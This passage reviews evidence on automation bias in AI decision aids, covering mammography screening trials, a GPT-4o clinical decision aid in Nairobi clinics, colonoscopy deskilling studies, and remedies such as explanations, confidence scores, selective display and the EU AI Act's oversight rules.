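*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the earlier analysis that produced the screening detection figures.

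| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of cancer-free women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

If radiologists had missed many more cancers because the AI did not mark them, interval cancers should have risen. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which makes a rise of more than 18% unlikely but doesn't establish a fall. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

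The MASAI trial can't show how many cancers the AI caused radiologists to miss, since each woman had only one kind of reading. Taib and colleagues' experiment allows a rough estimate. When readers used the AI, their detection rate for cancers that it missed fell by about 32 percentage points. If an AI missed one cancer per 1,000 women, a drop of that size would add about one missed cancer per 3,000 women. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found about four more cancers per 3,000 women. The two results are compatible because the experiment was designed to include many cancers that the AI missed, and these are rare in a screening programme. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

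Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested its decision aid, AI Consult, in two large studies. AI Consult uses the language model GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit and respond with a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to follow it.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned, within each clinic, to work with or without the aid. Physicians who did not know about the aid rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the aid. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The aid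 also prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

The latest Penda trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the aid and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the aid, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers again rated the aided clinicians' notes more highly. The aid therefore improved what clinicians wrote, but nobody has yet shown that it improved patients' health.

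An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, so under-reliance seems to have been a large problem. But reviewing red alerts can't reveal omission errors, because the aid gives no red alert in those cases.

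*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in western China of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The chatbot asked about symptoms for about three and a half minutes, then sent the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it.

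Tao and colleagues checked whether the 111 specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes about patients who had used the chatbot from notes about patients who had not, and it did little better than chance. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions.

This result is good evidence that the chatbot did not change the notes much overall, but weaker evidence about automation bias. The chatbot's diagnoses substantially agreed with the specialists' notes in about two thirds of cases. If it usually suggested what a specialist would have written anyway, copied notes would look the same as independent ones. A few wrong diagnoses that specialists copied would also be hard to detect among hundreds of ordinary notes. To find them, the researchers would have needed to check what the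 specialists wrote in the cases where the chatbot was wrong. An aid that leaves the notes unchanged is probably not removing many errors either. The chatbot's main measured benefits were shorter consultations and easier communication.

### Skill loss as a delayed cost

None of these trials tested whether clinicians became worse at working without the aid. Any such decline would cause harm later, when the aid fails or is unavailable.

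*Augmentation or erosion?* discusses the best-known evidence, a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. The study compared colonoscopies that nineteen endoscopists performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it, 1,443 in total. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the drop. For example, patients may have been healthier or endoscopists busier. Once AI was available, clinics may also have used it more for some kinds of patients than others, which would change the mix of patients examined without it. The review treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation, which seems right.

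A prospective trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists, who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the seven inexperienced endoscopists, a measure of polyp detection rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they stopped using it, which was not significantly different from the initial rate. The six experienced endoscopists showed no significant change. With so few endoscopists, the trial can't rule out a modest loss or gain in skill.

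Even if AI caused the whole drop in Poland, it could still be worth using. In two randomised trials, AI raised adenoma detection by 14.4 and 8.8 percentage points while it was on. If endoscopists lose 6 points whenever it is off, the share of colonoscopies in which they must use it to break even is:

6 ÷ (14.4 + 6) = 29%, or 6 ÷ (8.8 + 6) = 41%

A clinic that uses AI in nearly every colonoscopy would be much better off, while one that has it in only one room out of five would not. The calculation combines data from different hospitals and assumes that the gain lasts, so it shows only how the gains and losses compare.

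Skill loss can also make an aid look better than it is. Suppose endoscopists detect adenomas in 28% of patients before they get an aid and 36% with it, a gain of 8 points. If their unaided rate later falls to 22% while their aided rate stays at 36%, a new comparison will show a gain of 14 points, although patients examined with the aid are no better off than before. An assessor should therefore keep the original unaided baseline and report later ones beside it.

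Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest testing people periodically with the AI switched off and calculating a drift rate:

Drift rate = (later unaided performance − earlier unaided performance) ÷ time between the tests

They have tried the measure only in a computer simulation. In practice, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. It could realistically track a whole department this way, but not one doctor.

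### A monitoring procedure

An organisation can keep counting removed and added errors after the trial ends. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the aid silently before anyone sees its output. Penda called this shadow mode, and used it to log the alerts that clinicians without the aid would have received. The logs show how often the aid is right on local cases, and what people do without it.

2. Sample cases for unaided review. The sample should be random and include cases where the aid was silent, and the reviewers should not see its output. When problems are rare, random sampling finds very few errors. At MASAI's rates, 1,000 mammograms would include only one or two cancers that screening missed. The organisation therefore also needs to trace errors that come to light later, such as interval cancers. Where it is safe, users should handle some cases without the aid, to update the unaided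 baseline.

3. Log accepted and overridden advice, along with whether the advice was right. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still unresolved. In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower for clinicians with the aid than for those without it, so Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The rate then fell substantially. But a clinician who obeyed every alert would score perfectly, and the panel in the later trial judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An organisation should count bad advice that users followed as well as good advice they ignored.

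4. Insert known aid errors where this is safe. Archived cases are the safest place for them. In live work, someone must be certain to intercept the error before it affects anyone. Small tests prove little, because users who catch all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%. Each user's first planted error is also the most informative, since Manzey's students checked more carefully after a single failure.

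5. Repeat the count after every update of the aid. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography AI on the same examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. In MASAI, only mammograms with the highest score went to two radiologists, so under a similar rule an update could change who gets a second reader. Better average accuracy doesn't remove the need for a recount, because the new version may fail on cases that users have learned to leave to the old one.

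## Reducing automation bias without losing the aid's benefit

If users follow an aid's mistakes, an organisation can train them, change what the aid displays, or switch the aid off for some cases. Any of these can backfire, because people who become more sceptical of wrong advice often become more sceptical of right advice too. A remedy therefore has to pass the same test as the aid, which is whether users make fewer or less serious errors across all cases.

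If p is the aid accuracy, then:

Change in users' accuracy = (1 − p) × gain where the aid is wrong − p × loss where the aid is right

When an aid is right 90% of the time, a remedy reduces total errors only if it raises users' accuracy on the aid's failures by more than nine percentage points for every point it lowers their accuracy on the other cases. When the aid is right 99% of the time, the remedy has to gain more than 99 points for every point lost. A remedy that makes people generally more suspicious of a very accurate aid will therefore almost always add errors, although it may still be worthwhile if the aid's rare failures are extremely harmful.

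### Training, a second person and a reminder

The second study in Skitka's NASA report tested several remedies in the same flight simulator. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

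The researchers gave the crews one of three instructions. They also added the word "Verify" to every directive for half of the crews.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's directives | 3.31 |
| You must check them, plus teaching about omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the two kinds of error cut commission errors by about a third but had no effect on omission errors. This is probably because a directive from the aid reminds people of their training, whereas nothing appears on the message panel when the aid misses an event. Neither a second crew member nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error.

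Skitka reports that teaching also worked significantly better than only ordering people to check, but her figures don't support this. Her standard deviations put the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 at only about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The gap between 3.84 and 2.59 is less likely to be due to chance. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the order to check, which the taught group also received.

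She doesn't report how the training affected responses to correct directives, so we can't tell whether it reduced total errors. In her first experiment, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. If trained students got an additional 1.4% of those 88 events wrong, that would cancel a reduction of 1.25 commission errors.

The result for pairs is only weak evidence against having a second person check a decision separately, because both members of each of Skitka's pairs watched the same screen and saw the aid's messages at the same time. One member of each pair also had arithmetic to do.

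Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two kinds of instruction on people choosing job applicants with an AI-based dashboard. Participants who had read about possible system errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this was a correlation, so more careful people may have done both.

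Teaching people how an aid can fail seems to help more than reminding them to be careful. Letting them experience a failure may work better still, as a single early failure did for Manzey and colleagues' students.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Making users answer before they see the aid's advice forces them to search the evidence themselves, so it should reduce omission errors. But users then tend to stick to their first answers, as veterinary radiologists did in a study by Fogliato and colleagues, even when the AI was right.

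Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar reluctance to switch. They asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to only 49.8%, even though the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time.

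In a second experiment, with 100 people and harder puzzles, participants who had the AI saw its answer from the start. People working alone got 24.6% right, and the four groups with the AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The AI was right on 60% of these puzzles, so the aided groups closed at least four fifths of the gap between unaided people and the AI. People in the first experiment who answered before seeing the AI's answer closed only about a third. The two experiments used different people and puzzles, so this comparison is only suggestive.

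People's confidence explains some of their reluctance to adopt a conflicting AI answer. In the first experiment, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting one by about 42%. This helps only if people are usually right when they feel confident.

Having users answer before they see the aid's advice makes most sense when they are already good at the task and the main danger is that they will miss what the aid misses, as in screening mammograms. It's a poor choice when the aid is much more accurate than its users, since they will reject a lot of good advice. It also takes extra time on every case.

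### Showing how confident the aid is

A confidence score could in principle let people accept an aid's advice when it is likely to be right and check more carefully when it isn't. Cohen and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, along with two kinds of explanation. Eighty people answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

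| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Showing probabilities helped people recover from the AI's errors but made them reject more of its correct answers. Each effect was 7.5 points, and because the AI was right more often than wrong, overall accuracy fell slightly. If the AI had been right on 90% of questions and people had responded the same way, showing probabilities would have lowered accuracy by six points. But each group had only 20 people, so the true effect could be in either direction.

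People may also follow bad advice even when it comes with a low confidence score. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. They read 200 scans with and without an AI, two weeks apart and in random order. The AI's diagnosis came with a confidence figure and a coloured indicator, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on the diagnosis when confidence was low.

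The AI still misled users most often when the display showed a confidence of only 25%. At that confidence level, they were less accurate with the AI than without it.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives people something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the LSAT experiment, the AI model's explanations raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, and people did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. A remedy that improves accuracy in both cases will reduce errors whatever the aid's accuracy, as long as people keep responding in the same way.

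Even so, participants recovered from only 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers. Some participants would surely have got the remaining questions wrong on their own, so not all of those errors were automation bias. The LSAT experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how many were.

The same team found no such benefit for visual puzzles. In the experiment with 100 people, those who saw a written explanation recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors. This was the lowest rate of any aided group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When people answered first and saw an explanation last, the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. One possible reason is that a verbal account of a pattern of shapes is harder to check than an argument about an LSAT question, where a reader can compare each step with a few sentences that contain all the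 evidence.

#### Checking an AI's answers against a document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that explanations can make people much worse at catching errors. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, the second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

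The third and fourth rows of the table are estimates calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
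| Wrong answers caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Judgements correct overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |

Overall accuracy showed no statistically significant differences, but people made very different errors. They accepted almost every answer when they saw an explanation. When they saw three paragraphs, they caught the most wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes lacked the information needed to confirm them.

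The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided. The researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. People in this group also couldn't open the article. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, many of their errors were not automation bias, because they had no contrary evidence available. In the LSAT experiment, people could compare the explanation with the question.

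The effect on total errors depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept responding as they did here, they would judge more answers correctly with an explanation than with the full article once the AI was right on more than about 82% of answers. If the AI were right on 95% of answers, people would judge about 95% correctly with an explanation and 90% with the article.

That apparent advantage is misleading for a checking task, because someone who accepted every answer unread would also score 95%. The number of wrong answers users accept matters more, since rejecting a right answer usually takes only the time to look again. If the AI is 95% accurate, users shown an explanation would miss about three errors in every 100 answers, compared with about one for users shown the full article.

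Passages from a source are safer than an explanation if they let people judge the answer for themselves. They can still mislead, as when CORA's physicians abandoned correct answers because a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Any short passage should come with a link to the full document, especially when the answer summarises several parts of the text.

#### Explanation formats in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested different explanation formats on 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

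| | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also gave it the highest accuracy of the three, so some of the gain may have come from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes.

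The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of the AI's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. That advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists got 94.0% of those cases right with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. These may have been easier cases, with less room for an explanation to help, so it remains unclear whether the format itself makes a difference.

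When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% for a diagnosis alone. The list may have made the AI appear to have already considered the alternatives, a step doctors routinely take themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. The comparison may overstate the list's effect, however, because the formats failed on different cases and radiologists might have given some of the list's wrong answers anyway.

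Pictures that highlight what influenced the AI have also worked poorly. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023) reports that they did not make up for the accuracy clinicians lost when using a systematically biased AI.

### Hiding advice that is likely to mislead

If people follow bad advice despite a low confidence score, the aid could show its advice only where it is more likely to correct users than to mislead them, an approach called selective display. Users would decide the other cases alone.

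The knee-MRI study estimated what this would achieve. With all of the AI's advice, clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 readings, the advice led clinicians to correct 833 wrong diagnoses and to abandon 132 right ones. Those 132 cases made up 45.5% of the 290 remaining errors. That share is high partly because the AI had removed so many other errors, since clinicians made about 1,020 without it.

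The researchers then modelled how the AI's chances of correcting and misleading a clinician varied with its output. The AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them when its output was in the middle range, where its prediction of a torn ligament was least certain. For the 16 of 200 scans in the middle range, the researchers replaced each clinician's aided answer with that clinician's unaided answer.

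| | All advice shown | Risky advice hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses corrected by right advice | 833 | 806 | −3.2% |
| Right diagnoses lost to wrong advice | 132 | 77 | −41.7% |
| Total errors | 290 | 265 | −8.6% |

The trade-off is less favorable than the percentages suggest. Hiding the advice preserved 55 correct diagnoses but lost 27 corrections, or about one correction for every two errors avoided. Overall accuracy would rise from 96.4% to about 96.7%. Hiding the advice therefore still passes the test for a remedy, and it would take clinicians no extra time on the other 184 scans.

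The real gain could be smaller. The researchers used the same scans to choose which advice to hide and to estimate the benefit, so the cutoffs may fit those scans better than new ones. Also, nobody worked with the selective version. Clinicians who saw only the AI's more confident diagnoses might come to trust them more, which could raise the number of remaining cases above 77.

The best cutoffs also differed between groups. Clinicians without sports-medicine training were easier to sway than experts, but they gained far more from the AI. Hiding risky advice cut the experts' errors by an estimated 12.1% and the non-specialists' by 5.2%.

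In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated a more flexible version using emergency-department records from two US hospitals. A second model, the auditor, learned to identify and hide the first model's predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain. When the first model was better than the clinicians, clinicians did better with selective display than with no aid.

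That result doesn't show whether selective display beats showing everything, which an assessor also needs to know. The simulated clinicians also followed fixed rules, accepting every warning about certain high-risk patients and 20% of other warnings, so they could not become more trusting or more suspicious when predictions disappeared. Brown and colleagues say researchers should study those reactions before any real use.

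There are other reasons to expect selective display to help in some settings. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did worse with an AI's prediction than without it when the prediction was uncertain, and in the model by Amin and colleagues, it is better to withhold advice that mostly repeats what the user already knows.

However, users must be able to tell why an aid is showing no advice. If an aid normally gives a diagnosis for every scan, users will notice when one is missing. But prescribing software shows nothing for most orders because it has found no problem. If it also showed nothing when it had no reliable advice, doctors would probably treat the doubtful orders as safe, and selective display would cause omission errors. Such an aid needs a separate message to tell users that it has no reliable advice and that they should check the case themselves.

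### Awareness and the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, names automation bias directly. These systems include many used in hiring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply them so that overseers can "remain aware" that people may rely on the output automatically or too heavily. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

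These requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Union's amending regulation, in force since July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

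The evidence suggests that awareness helps a little. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after learning about automation bias, but they still followed more than two of the six wrong directives and missed just as many unannounced events. Under Article 14, people are supposed to "remain" aware, but Skitka tested the students in the same session as the training, so her experiment can't show whether the effect would last a month.

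The knee-MRI study suggests that users may not recognize when an aid has misled them, even after a warning. Before the test, its clinicians saw examples of the AI's mistakes and were warned not to rely on it completely. The 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards knew that the AI made mistakes, but all denied that it had misled them. Showing users their own errors, as in the monitoring procedure with planted mistakes, would probably work better than a general warning.

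The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the awareness requirement for being hard to enforce, for placing the duty on the companies that provide AI systems, and for doing too little about design and working conditions. The experiments support the point about design. In the LSAT experiment, people's accuracy varied by up to 24 points depending on what they saw beside the AI's answer. Article 14 does allow for design measures, since it requires providers to build oversight tools into the system where technically feasible or to specify measures for the organisation using it.

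The awareness clause also mentions only over-reliance. A company could comply by making users so suspicious that they reject good advice, and their total errors would rise. An organisation should therefore measure both kinds of error before and after any training it introduces for compliance.

For some systems that identify people by biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Separate verification matters because, as Skitka's pairs show, two officers who both see the system's proposed match before they compare the faces may make the same mistake. At least one should therefore judge the faces without knowing what the system proposed.
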